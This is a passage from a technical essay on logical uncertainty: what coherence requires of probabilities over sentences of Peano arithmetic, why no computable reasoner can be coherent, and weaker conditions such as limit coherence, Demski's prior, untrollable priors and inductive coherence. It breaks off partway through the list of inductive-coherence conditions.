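# Coherence conditions for probabilities over logical sentences, and whether they are the right target

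## What coherence requires of probabilities over logical sentences

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. The definition of π fixes that digit, but nobody has the computing power to find it, so it is reasonable to give each of the ten candidates a probability of about 1/10. Mathematicians often hold similar graded beliefs about unproved conjectures, or about whether some enormous number N is prime (roughly 1/ln N, before any divisibility tests). Researchers who study logical uncertainty ask what rules such probabilities should obey. The classical answer is coherence, which applies the ordinary laws of probability to the sentences of a formal language. Every provable sentence gets probability 1, and if two sentences exclude each other,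 the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use a black box to distinguish logical uncertainty from the everyday kind. A ball goes in at one chute, passes through a Rube Goldberg machine (an absurdly complicated contraption) and comes out at one of two others. Someone who has never seen inside may be unsure where the ball will come out because she doesn't know which machine the box holds. This is uncertainty about the world, and opening the box would reduce it. An engineer who has the full plans may be just as unsure, because tracing the ball through every lever takes more time than she has. She could work out the answer by thinking longer, without observing anything more. Standard probability theory can't represent the engineer's uncertainty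 because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner who knows which machine is in the box also knows everything that follows from that, including where the ball comes out.

In 2015 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. It was the third of six reports on MIRI's research agenda. According to MIRI's January 2015 announcement, *New report*, there was not yet a satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty, and people who wanted to build highly reliable artificial reasoners would need a better one. An AI system that works out the consequences of a plan, or the effects of running a piece of software, is in the engineer's position nearly all the time.

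### Sentences, theories and extensions

Assigning probabilities to mathematical claims requires a precise definition of those claims. A *sentence* is a statement in a formal language with no free variables. "Every number greater than 1 has a prime factor" is a sentence, but "x is even" is not, because x is unspecified. A *theory* is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. This section uses the example of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, which cover counting, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Numbers can encode programs and their runs, so PA's language can express claims about any computation, including a sentence that is true exactly if the machine in the box drops the ball into the top chute.

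PA proves some sentences and *refutes* others, meaning that it proves their negations. The sentences it neither proves nor refutes are *independent*. Kurt Gödel showed that such sentences exist, and "PA is consistent" is one of them (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that PA proves nothing false).

A *complete consistent extension* of PA settles every sentence of the language as true or false, agrees with PA, and contains no contradiction. One extension consists of all the sentences true of the ordinary natural numbers. Another contains "PA is inconsistent", which leads to no contradiction because PA cannot prove its own consistency. This extension describes a number system with additional, infinitely large "numbers", one of which codes a supposed proof that 0 = 1. Each independent sentence divides the extensions into those that accept it and those that reject it. Adding one consistent axiom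 to PA still leaves some sentences independent, so the dividing never stops, and PA has uncountably many complete consistent extensions. They all agree on exactly those sentences that PA proves or refutes.

### The conditions

Fix a theory T, such as PA, and let P give every sentence of its language a number from 0 to 1. P is coherent with respect to T if, for all sentences φ and ψ:

- P(φ) = 1 whenever T proves φ;
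- P(φ) = 0 whenever T refutes φ;
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

The value 0 for refutable sentences is there for convenience. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, write down only the rule for theorems and the rule for sums, and the rest follows. Logic alone proves that φ and "not φ" are not both true, so the sum rule gives P(φ or not φ) = P(φ) + P(not φ). But "φ or not φ" is a theorem and has probability 1. Therefore

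P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1,

and if T refutes φ, then "not φ" takes the whole 1 and leaves 0 for φ.

Now suppose T proves that φ implies ψ. Then T also proves that φ and "not ψ" are not both true, and the sum rule applies to that pair:

P(φ or not ψ) = P(φ) + P(not ψ) = P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ).

A sentence cannot be more probable than one it provably implies. If φ provably implies ψ, then φ and ¬ψ are mutually exclusive, so P(φ) + P(¬ψ) is the probability of their disjunction, which cannot exceed 1. Since P(¬ψ) = 1 − P(ψ), it follows that P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). If ψ also provably implies φ, the two probabilities are equal.

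Yuan makes that last fact an axiom, alongside probability 1 for a trivially true sentence and a splitting rule, P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), which also follows from the sum rule. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a reader's guide to a draft paper, instead combines the splitting rule with probability 1 for tautologies and 0 for contradictions. Several readers tried to derive from those axioms that "p and q" has the same probability as "q and p", failed, and concluded that the axioms needed repair. The sum rule stated above has no such gap, because it applies whenever T *proves* that two sentences exclude each other, regardless of how they are written.

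The inequality P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) is also much stronger than it seems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a theorem, and every sentence provably implies a theorem, including "1 + 1 = 2". A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. No computable reasoner can satisfy this requirement for every sentence.

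### Coherence as a distribution over extensions

Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the complete consistent extensions of T. P(φ) is the probability that an extension drawn from that distribution contains φ.

Every such distribution yields a coherent P. A theorem belongs to every extension, so its probability is 1, and a refutable sentence belongs to none, so its probability is 0. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, no extension contains both. The extensions that contain "φ or ψ" then split into those that contain φ and those that contain ψ, so the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the probabilities of φ and ψ.

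Two sentences A and B can each be independent of a theory even though A provably implies B. In PA, B could be "PA is consistent" and A could be "PA with B as an extra axiom is consistent". A contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in the larger theory, so A implies B, and Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of the converse. No extension contains A without B, so the weight is divided among extensions that contain both sentences, only B, or neither. The weights below are arbitrary.

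| Group of extensions | Weight | Contains A? | Contains B? | Contains "A or not B"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | yes | yes | yes |
| not A and B | 0.2 | no | yes | no |
| neither | 0.5 | no | no | yes |

Adding the weights marked "yes" for each sentence gives P(A) = 0.3, P(B) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and P(A or not B) = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

Suppose a reasoner announces P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.5 instead. The extensions with A now weigh 0.6, and every one of them contains B, so B has at least 0.6 already. To bring B down to 0.5, the group "not A and B" would need a weight of −0.1. No distribution does that. (The sum rule exposes the same fault: P(A or not B) would have to be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.)

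The three weights in the table don't determine the probabilities of sentences unrelated to A and B, so many distributions have the same three weights. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues worked out when a partial specification like this can be extended to all sentences. They also noted that a reasoner's knowledge seldom determines a unique full assignment.

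The other direction takes more work, because one has to produce the distribution given only a coherent P. The *Walkthrough* describes a procedure that does this by building an extension of T at random. The procedure uses a list of all the sentences of the language, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, which exists because each sentence is a finite string of symbols. It starts with T alone and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability P(φ₁), adding φ₁ on heads or "not φ₁" on tails. For φ₂, the probability of heads is the conditional probability of φ₂ given the sentence just added. If that sentence was φ₁, this is P(φ₁ and φ₂) / P(φ₁). The procedure continues down the list, each time conditioning on everything added so far. If the earlier choices already imply the next sentence or its negation, the conditional probability is 1 or 0.

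For each sentence, the process eventually adds either it or its negation, so the result is complete. It is also consistent with probability 1. A proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences, so if the result were inconsistent, the sentences added by some finite stage would already be inconsistent. Their conjunction would be refutable and so have probability 0, and the coins produce such a combination with probability 0.

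It remains to show that the finished extension contains φ with probability P(φ). Let S be the conjunction of everything added so far and ψ the next sentence on the list. After the toss, the conditional probability of φ changes from P(φ given S) to either P(φ given S and ψ) or P(φ given S and not ψ). By the splitting rule, the average of those two values, weighted by the chances of heads and tails, is P(φ given S). So a single toss may raise or lower the conditional probability, but its average over all possible tosses stays at its starting value, P(φ). (Probabilists call such a process a martingale.) When φ's own turn comes, the conditional probability becomes 1 if φ is added and 0 if it isn't, and stays there. Its average is then the probability that the extension contains φ, which must therefore be P(φ).

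With the numbers from the table, A goes in with probability 0.3, and B then follows. "Not A" goes in with probability 0.7, and B then goes in with conditional probability 0.2/0.7, about 0.29. The three groups again have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Settling B first gives the same result, since B goes in with probability 0.5 and A then goes in with conditional probability 0.6 given B.

Yuan states the theorem for *models* of T, meaning structures in which the axioms hold. This is equivalent to stating it for complete consistent sets of sentences, because each model makes exactly one such set true and, by Gödel's completeness theorem, each such set has a model. In terms of models, someone whose probabilities are coherent with respect to PA is uncertain only about which of the structures satisfying PA is the "true" natural numbers, which is quite different from being uncertain about where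 a ball will come out.

### Impossible possibilities, and a prior over them

The engineer with the plans considers two outcomes, one of which is logically impossible, but she doesn't know which one. Soares and Fallenstein thought it natural to extend probability theory to cover such outcomes. This led them to ask what exactly a logically impossible possibility is, and which prior probability distribution over such possibilities is reasonable.

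The standard definition of an impossible possibility, which comes from Gaifman's theorem, is any consistent assignment of truth values to all sentences, or equivalently a complete consistent extension of PA. As it stands, this doesn't help the engineer predict which chute the ball will come out of. If the ball comes out at all, a long enough proof can trace its path, so PA proves which chute it uses. Every extension then agrees, and the wrong chute gets probability zero from the start.

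Soares and Fallenstein therefore let a limited reasoner treat any assignment of truth values that looks consistent *so far* as a possibility, provided she discards it as soon as she finds a contradiction. The engineer can begin by treating both chutes as possible and rule one out once her deductions contradict it. This is closer to how mathematicians change their minds. Yuan points out that a coherent reasoner revises her probabilities when she accepts something new, such as the consistency of PA, whereas people also revise theirs just because they have thought longer and proved more. Soares and Fallenstein left open how a limited reasoner should approximate a distribution over complete theories in this way.

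Coherence does little to narrow the choice of prior, so a good prior has to satisfy further conditions. For example, a prior that puts all its weight on a single extension, even one that contains "PA is inconsistent", is coherent, although it assigns probability 0 or 1 to every sentence of arithmetic.

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda contains two further conditions. First, a reasoner who does not take PA for granted should still give nonzero probability to the set of complete extensions of PA. Because PA has infinitely many axioms, each could be quite probable alone while the probability that all of them hold is zero, just as a coin biased towards heads has zero probability of landing heads forever. Second, the prior should be computably approximable, meaning that a program can output a sequence of probabilities that converges to it. A limited reasoner could then start from a rough version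 and refine it, and Soares and Fallenstein saw this refinement as the whole problem of logical uncertainty in miniature. It is hard to satisfy all the desired conditions at once. Hutter and colleagues had defined a prior with attractive properties, but no program can approximate it.

A MIRI workshop in December 2013 had produced a longer list of conditions. Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, imagines a mathematician who keeps only a finite set of sentences in her head, and whose beliefs must respect only the equivalences she can prove without leaving that set. The participants wanted her prior to be computable, and they wanted a quick way to approximate the effect of learning a new axiom. As the set grows to include the whole language, her probabilities should approach a coherent limit, whatever the order in which the sentences are added. Any sentence of length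 ℓ should get a probability of at least 2^−ℓ unless coherence forces it to 0, so that no sentence that might be true starts with a negligible probability. Finally, if she learns that 90 per cent of a long list of sentences are true, she should give each one a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence requires otherwise. This condition about statistics was the hardest to state formally and took up most of the discussion.

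Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it was hard to specify a satisfactory prior, partly because it was not yet clear which properties are desirable or which are possible.

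## Why no computable reasoner is coherent, and whether coherence is still worth wanting

No program can compute a coherent assignment for PA, or even come usefully close to one on every sentence. The proof uses only the conditions that theorems get probability 1 and refutable sentences get probability 0, so dropping the sum rule doesn't avoid the result.

### The uncomputability proof

Suppose a program could take any sentence of PA's language and eventually print a number within 1/4 of that sentence's probability under a coherent P. It would print at least 3/4 for every theorem and at most 1/4 for every refutable sentence. Let R be the program that answers "yes" if this number is at least 1/2 and "no" otherwise. R always answers, with "yes" for every theorem, "no" for every refutable sentence, and either one for an independent sentence.

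If R existed, one could use it to build a sentence that it gets wrong:

1. Make a numbered list of all formulas with one free variable x. Putting a formula's own number in place of x turns it into a sentence. If formula 12 is "x is even", for example, the sentence is "12 is even".
2. Write a program D that takes a number n, builds the sentence for formula n in this way, runs R on it and prints the reverse of R's verdict: 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". D always halts, because R does.
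3. "D prints 1 on input x" is also a formula with one free variable, so it is somewhere on the list. Call its number d.
4. Run D on d. The sentence that D builds is "D prints 1 on input d".

PA proves this sentence if it is true and refutes it if it is false. That follows from the representability theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues state in *Logical Induction*: for any program that halts on every input, PA can prove what the program prints on each one. If R answers "yes" to the sentence, D prints 0, so the sentence is false, PA refutes it, and R should have answered "no". If R answers "no", D prints 1, PA proves the sentence, and R should have answered "yes". R is wrong either way, so there is no such program, and no program that approximates P to within 1/4. (Like nearly everything in this subject, the proof assumes that PA is consistent.)

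A different fixed tolerance for error doesn't help. With a tolerance of 0.49, theorems would still get at least 0.51 and refutable sentences at most 0.49, so rounding would separate them. The proof fails at a tolerance of 1/2, but a program can meet that standard by assigning 1/2 to every sentence.

The proof allows a program that keeps revising its probabilities so that they converge to P for each sentence. But no program can work out, for every sentence, a day on which the current answer is within 1/4 of the final one. If one could, we could wait until that day and print the current answer, and the proof rules out any program that gets within 1/4 for every sentence. A reasoner who revises like this therefore has no general way to tell how close she is to the right probability.

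### Certainty about the wrong things

Coherence may still be worth aiming at even if no computable reasoner can achieve it. The second objection is that coherence rules out the kind of uncertainty we want to model. PA proves the output of every program that halts, so a coherent reasoner is already certain of the 87,653rd digit of π and of which chute the ball will take. She can be unsure only about sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves.

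Garrabrant and colleagues trace this complaint back to the statistician I. J. Good, who recognised in 1950 that coherent probabilities require logical omniscience. In 1967 Leonard Savage, another statistician, raised the same problem and asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. That same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed approximate forms of coherence and weaker versions of the betting argument for it.

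Coherence also rules out a common way of gaining confidence in mathematics. David Corfield, who has written on the philosophy of mathematics, gave an example in the comments under Yuan's article. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a frustum (a cone with its tip cut off) and is 50 per cent sure it is right. A friend tells her that when the height is zero, so that the frustum is a flat ring, the formula gives the correct area. Suppose she had assigned a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong but still passing this check. Her probability that it would pass was then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and by Bayes' theorem her confidence in the formula rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent.

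A coherent reasoner could never make that update. Simple algebra shows that the formula passes the check, so she gave that fact probability 1 from the start, and conditioning on it changes nothing.

### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument for coherence treats probabilities as betting prices. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the early twentieth century. A ticket on φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and a reasoner with P(φ) = 0.3 is willing to buy or sell such tickets at 30 cents. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the reasoner, that together guarantee her a loss.

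Suppose φ and ψ exclude each other, and a reasoner assigns P(φ) = 0.3, P(ψ) = 0.4 and P(φ or ψ) = 0.6. A ticket on a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and she will buy or sell it for her probability in dollars. A bookie sells her tickets on φ and ψ for 70 cents in total and buys a ticket on "φ or ψ" from her for 60 cents, which puts him 10 cents ahead. If φ or ψ is true, he owes her $1 and she owes him $1. If neither is true, nobody owes anything. He keeps the 10 cents in either case. If P(φ or ψ) were 0.8, he would make the opposite trades and again gain 10 cents. She is safe from both strategies only if P(φ or ψ) is 0.7, the sum of the other two probabilities.

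The same reasoning leads to the omniscience that Good complained about. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookie can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Suppose she gives each of the ten candidates for the 87,653rd digit of π a probability of 0.1, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A bookie who has computed the digit can pay her 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if that digit is correct. She is certain to lose 90 cents, in the sense that PA proves it. To be safe from every such bookie, she would have to know every theorem, which Yuan calls much too strong a requirement for a reasoner who isn't logically omniscient.

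What the argument requires of a reasoner depends on which truths the bookie may exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives axioms that require probability 1 for tautologies, the truths of propositional logic, and mentions a stricter version that requires it for all logical truths. A program can satisfy the requirement for tautologies by treating every sentence not built from others with "and", "or" and "not" as the toss of a separate fair coin, and letting P(φ) be the proportion of outcomes that make φ true. This assignment respects the sum rule whenever propositional logic alone shows that two sentences exclude each other. But it gives "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of 1/2, so a reasoner needs to know more than propositional logic. No program can satisfy the axioms if they also require certainty about every theorem of PA.

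### Bets that nobody can settle

A bookie and a reasoner who bet on a horse race can wait for the result. If they bet on an open conjecture, they may wait forever, because mathematicians might never prove or refute it. Suppose a ticket pays only when PA proves its sentence. The bookie makes the same trades as before, against the same prices for φ and ψ. His results are as follows:

| What PA proves | Bookie's result if P(φ or ψ) = 0.6 | Bookie's result if P(φ or ψ) = 0.8 |
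|---|---|---|
| φ, and therefore "φ or ψ" | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |
| ψ, and therefore "φ or ψ" | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |
| "φ or ψ", but neither φ nor ψ | +$1.10 | −$0.90 |
| none of the three | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

The case in the third row is easy to produce. Let φ be an independent sentence and ψ its negation. "φ or not φ" is a theorem of logic, so the ticket on it pays at once, while the other two tickets never pay. With P(φ or ψ) = 0.8, the bookie has sold the ticket that pays and bought the two that don't, and he loses 90 cents. He no longer has a sure gain. With P(φ or ψ) = 0.6 he still does, because a proof of φ or of ψ immediately gives a proof of "φ or ψ". The argument therefore enforces only half of the sum rule:

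P(φ) + P(ψ) ≤ P(φ or ψ).

The objection appears in a post on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum that MIRI's *February 2016 Newsletter* (2016) listed among its research updates. The post calls the inequality "sub-additivity", but mathematicians usually call it superadditivity because the whole may exceed the sum of its parts. Coherent probabilities also satisfy it, so the objection shows only that this argument gives no reason to insist on coherence, not that coherence is a mistake.

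Paying on proof also changes what the prices mean. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that traders in such a market would be predicting whether someone will prove a sentence rather than whether it is true. A trader who knew that φ was independent would pay nothing for a ticket on φ or on its negation.

Paying according to what holds among the numbers checked so far would not fix this. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the counterexample "There is an x such that x ≥ y for every y". It is false, because there is no largest number, but it is true among the numbers up to t for every t, with x = t. They also prove that no computable schedule of payments can tend to $1 for every true sentence and $0 for every false one if the sentences may contain four alternating layers of "there is" and "for every". Such a schedule would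 define arithmetical truth in a way that Tarski's theorem rules out.

### Two ways to recover the sum rule

Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, keeps the rule that a bet pays only when somebody comes to know the outcome, but changes the logic. In intuitionistic logic, "A or not A" isn't a general law, and a ticket on "A or B" wins only when a ticket on A or a ticket on B wins, so the case in the third row of the table never produces a payment. The bookie now gains 10 cents in every case if P(φ or ψ) is 0.6 or 0.8, and the only safe value is again 0.7. Weatherson proves that a reasoner avoids this kind of Dutch book exactly when her probabilities obey the intuitionistic version of the axioms.

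The proposal gives up certainty in "A or not A". Weatherson accepts this, arguing that in a murder case it can be sensible to pay less than 50 cents each for a ticket on a suspect's guilt and a ticket on his innocence, because the truth may never come out. But the proposal doesn't help the engineer, because Weatherson assumes that everyone who bets is logically proficient, and intuitionistic arithmetic settles the output of every halting program just as PA does.

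Garrabrant and colleagues keep classical logic but change how to value a share that hasn't paid. They value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly and agrees with everything proved so far. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10 in all of them. The trader is then at least $5 ahead, even though PA will never prove either sentence alone.

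This removes the bookie's loss in the table. If PA also proves that φ and ψ exclude each other, exactly one of them is true in each remaining assignment, so his two tickets are together worth $1. That covers the $1 he owes on "φ or ψ", and he keeps his 10 cents. Both halves of the sum rule hold again. The method doesn't assume omniscience, since it uses only the theorems proved so far.

In the market that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe, a trade goes through only if the trader would remain solvent in every assignment still open. Shares with a guaranteed value of $10 can therefore back further trades, even though nobody will ever collect the money.

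An intuitionist would object that each of these assignments makes either φ or "not φ" true, which is the principle in dispute. Weatherson, following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, makes the same objection to Dutch book arguments that assume "p or not p". The underlying disagreement is about whether an arithmetical sentence can be true even if nobody could ever find out. Someone who thinks it can, as most mathematicians do, has good reason to accept the assignments and the sum rule with them.

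Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that the valuations ignore what is inside "there is" and "for every" claims, so they don't connect a claim about one number with the claim that some such number exists. They add that the valuations depend on a particular theory, such as PA, with no account of why anyone should trust it. In their own proposal, traders pay to play a game about the sentence. The owner of a ticket on "there is an x such that A(x)" may exchange it for a claim that A holds of at least one number in a finite set she chooses. If the sentence is "for every x, A(x)", her opponent chooses the finite set, and she must defend A for all of its members. The game continues until a computation can check the remaining claim. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that the game's prices needn't match the traders' probabilities that the sentence is true.

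### An ideal to approximate

Soares and Fallenstein knew in 2015 that no program could be coherent and treated coherence as an ideal to approximate. The betting argument gives this view some support. A reasoner is open to some Dutch book at any finite time, but each particular book stops working as her probabilities for the sentences in it converge.

However, a bookie can keep changing the sentences. A reasoner might price "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 90 cents until she has computed the digit, and then correct the price to $1 or 0. Her probability for every such sentence converges to the right value. But each day the bookie can sell her a ticket on a digit she hasn't computed yet. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, as they appear to be, he pays out an average of 10 cents per ticket and makes 80 cents, and he can do this forever.

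When MIRI invited readers to discuss the report online, one raised a more general version of this problem. A prior can have properties that its computable approximations lack, and the reader doubted that it was useful to judge a prior on its own by how it behaves with unlimited resources. Deduction changes a reasoner's probabilities as she uses more computing power, so the reader thought one should test how the entire algorithm that assigns them behaves in the limit. The person who replied (probably Soares or Fallenstein, since the same person corrected a typo in the paper) agreed, but kept the conditions on priors as a "litmus test" for whether an idea was worth looking into, and expected that researchers would have to develop the prior together with the algorithm that approximates it.

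## Weaker conditions that a computable reasoner can meet

The mildest weakening of coherence, called limit coherence, requires only that a reasoner's probabilities converge to coherent values. The uncomputability proof does not rule this out. In 2012 Abram Demski described a prior that a program can approximate with probabilities that converge to it.

### Demski's prior

Demski's prior comes from a process that builds a random theory, starting with T. The process draws sentences at random, favoring short ones, and adds each sentence that is consistent with the theory so far and discards the rest. Every sentence and its negation are eventually drawn, and exactly one of the two ends up in the theory, so the result is a complete consistent extension of T. P(φ) is the probability that this extension contains φ, and P is coherent by Gaifman's theorem. The coin-tossing procedure described earlier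 also built a random extension, but it needed a coherent P to set the coins, whereas this process needs only a way to draw sentences.

Suppose A and B are sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved, A provably implies B, and only A, B and their negations are drawn, each with equal probability. If A is drawn first, B follows. If "not B" is drawn first, "not A" follows. If B is drawn first, A is still undecided, and if "not A" is drawn first, B is still undecided. In both of these cases, the undecided sentence is equally likely to be accepted or rejected. Adding up the cases gives P(A) = 3/8 and P(B) = 5/8.

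No program can run this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. But a program can approximate it by searching for contradictions, with a higher limit on proof length each day. On day n, it discards a sentence only if it finds a contradiction within that day's limit. Until it finds the proof that A implies B, it treats the two sentences as unrelated and gives each probability 1/2. Afterwards it gives A 3/8 and B 5/8. In any run of the process, the program eventually finds every contradiction among the first thousand draws, so it stops changing which of them it discards. Its probabilities therefore converge to P.

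Limit coherence doesn't help the engineer. She could satisfy it while giving 100 per cent to both "the program outputs 0" and "the program outputs 1" until she has run the program, and correcting herself then. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose, since she wanted a sensible estimate before running it. The problem is general, because any program whose probabilities have a coherent limit can be changed so that on day n it gives probability 1 to every sentence with more than n symbols. Each sentence has a fixed length, so the change affects it for only finitely many days and the limit stays the same. Yet on every day the changed program gives probability 1 to all but finitely many sentences, including contradictions.

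### Two more demands on the limit

Researchers also wanted the limiting probabilities to satisfy *non-dogmatism*, which means they are never 0 or 1 for a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. Demski's prior has this property because, if φ is independent of T, either φ or "not φ" could be the first sentence drawn, so both have positive probability.

*Gaifman inductivity* requires a reasoner's confidence in "for every x, ψ(x)" to go to 1 as she confirms ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. If PA proves each instance separately, a coherent reasoner who meets this condition must be certain of the general claim, even if PA can't prove it.

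Gaifman inductivity and non-dogmatism conflict in arithmetic. "PA is consistent" amounts to "for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and PA proves each instance. Gaifman inductivity therefore requires probability 1 for an independent sentence, which non-dogmatism forbids. A prior can meet both conditions only if non-dogmatism is limited to sentences that hold in some structure where every object has a name. This limit excludes structures in which PA is inconsistent, because they contain extra numbers that no numeral names. The prior that Hutter and colleagues constructed meets both conditions in this restricted sense, but no program can approximate it.

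No other prior avoids this problem. Suppose a program's probabilities converge to a coherent and Gaifman inductive P. The self-reference used in the uncomputability proof also gives a sentence φ that is equivalent to "for every day, there is a later day on which the program gives φ a probability below 1/100". The contradiction then takes three steps:

1. Suppose φ is false. Then from some day N on, the program always gives φ at least 1/100. This fact is a general claim about days, and PA can prove each instance by running the program for that day, so P gives the claim probability 1. But the claim refutes φ, so P(φ) = 0, and the program's probabilities for φ must eventually fall below 1/100 after all.
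2. So φ is true, and the program's probability for φ falls below 1/100 again and again. Since these probabilities converge to P(φ), P(φ) is at most 1/100.
3. But φ is itself a general claim about days. For each day, PA can prove that a suitable later day exists by running the program until one comes. Gaifman inductivity therefore requires P(φ) = 1.

The first two steps apply inductivity only to Π₁ sentences, which are general claims whose instances a computation can check one by one. The sentence φ is a more complicated Π₂ sentence, with the form "for every x there is a y such that ...". Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved at a July 2013 workshop that even requiring inductivity only for Π₁ sentences has a bad consequence. A reasoner who meets some plausible coherence conditions and converges to certainty about every true Π₁ sentence gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short,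 true Π₂ sentences. MIRI released their report in December 2014.

A designer who wants a prior with a computable approximation has to give up Gaifman inductivity, which Demski's prior lacks. A reasoner who uses Demski's prior never becomes certain that PA is consistent, however many proofs she checks. This seems a smaller loss than being unable to approximate the prior, since mathematicians also don't treat a conjecture as certain after checking many cases.

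### Conditions that apply on a particular day

The engineer also needs conditions on the probabilities she has today. One coherence rule is that a sentence can't be more probable than one it implies. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in 2014 proposed applying this rule only once the reasoner has proved the implication. *Relative coherence* extends this idea to the other rules. If the reasoner's search has found a contradiction in "not φ", then P(φ) = 1. If it has found a contradiction between φ and ψ, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

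A program can check these conditions, but they allow many different assignments of probability. Once the reasoner has proved that a distant digit of π has exactly one value, her probabilities for the ten possible digits must add up to 1. She may still give 0.91 to the digit 7 and 0.01 to each of the others, with no reason for favouring 7. Relative coherence also doesn't require her to generalise. If she has proved for a thousand programs that two outputs exclude each other, she may ignore the pattern for the next program until she proves it there too.

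Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, return to Savage's question of how to represent uncertainty so that people can learn by thinking. They discuss two existing answers. One drops the rule that a reasoner with probabilities for two sentences must also have probabilities for their combinations. The other, which they trace to Good, drops the requirement to use all of one's evidence. They instead propose accepting incoherence and measuring it. The rate of incoherence compares a bookie's guaranteed profit with the size of the bets he needs to make it. In the earlier example with prices of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the bookie gained 10 cents from three $1 tickets, a rate of 1/30 if the size of the bets is the tickets' total face value.

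Seidenfeld and his co-authors offer the rate as a guide to personal uncertainties about mathematics. It doesn't work as a score for a reasoner's probabilities over the whole language, at least when measured by face value. A bookie who knows every theorem gains 50 cents per dollar from a reasoner who gives every sentence 1/2, and the uncomputability proof implies that no program can guarantee a lower rate on every sentence. Yet assigning 1/2 to each of the ten possible values of a digit of π is clearly worse than assigning 1/10 to each, although a bookie who knows the digit can gain 90 cents per dollar from a reasoner who assigns 1/10.

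If a reasoner updates on a proof by conditioning on what it proves, someone can keep lowering her probability for a sentence by choosing which proofs to show her. Suppose she gives A and B probability 1/2 each, treats them as independent, and then learns that A implies B. This rules out the quarter of cases in which A is true and B is false, so her probability for A falls to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. If she also gave C and D probability 1/2 each, independently of the rest, then learning that A implies C lowers it to 1/5, and learning that A implies D lowers it to 1/9. After ten such proofs it is 1/1025. There is always another proof of this kind to show her, because every sentence implies every theorem and she has yet to recognise most theorems.

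*All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses this effect to prove that a "troll" who selects which proofs such a reasoner sees can push her probability for a statement arbitrarily far up or down. A troll who alternates between raising and lowering her probability can prevent it from converging, so the reasoner loses even limit coherence.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way to avoid this. His prior draws a sequence of sentences, as Demski's does, but the sequence only has to be consistent in propositional logic. The reasoner treats the proved sentences she sees as successive draws from this sequence. When she updates, she uses the fact that a particular sentence came next, not just that it is true. As long as φ doesn't contradict what she has seen, it could be the next draw, so its probability can't fall below its chance of being drawn. The same limit applies to "not φ",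 so a troll can't push φ's probability too close to 1. Her probabilities converge to a coherent assignment.

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center's *Research update* introduced another principle about how estimates change: an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If the engineer expects that another hour of tracing levers will, on average, raise her probability for the top chute from 0.5 to 0.7, she should already be at 0.7. Ordinary Bayesian reasoners have this property when they expect new observations. The center's researchers were exploring how to state it formally for estimators that consider new arguments.

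### Inductive coherence

In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a condition that requires a reasoner to generalise from patterns in what is provable. Let Mₙ(φ) be the probability that a program M gives φ on day n. A sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... is *quickly computable* if some Turing machine (an idealised computer) writes out the sentences in order and reaches φₙ within a time polynomial in n. The machine only has to write the sentences and needn't prove them. M is *inductively coherent* with respect to T if it meets three conditions:

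- Mₙ(⊥) goes to 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction.
- Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever the sequence is quickly computable and T proves, for every n, that φₙ implies φₙ₊₁.
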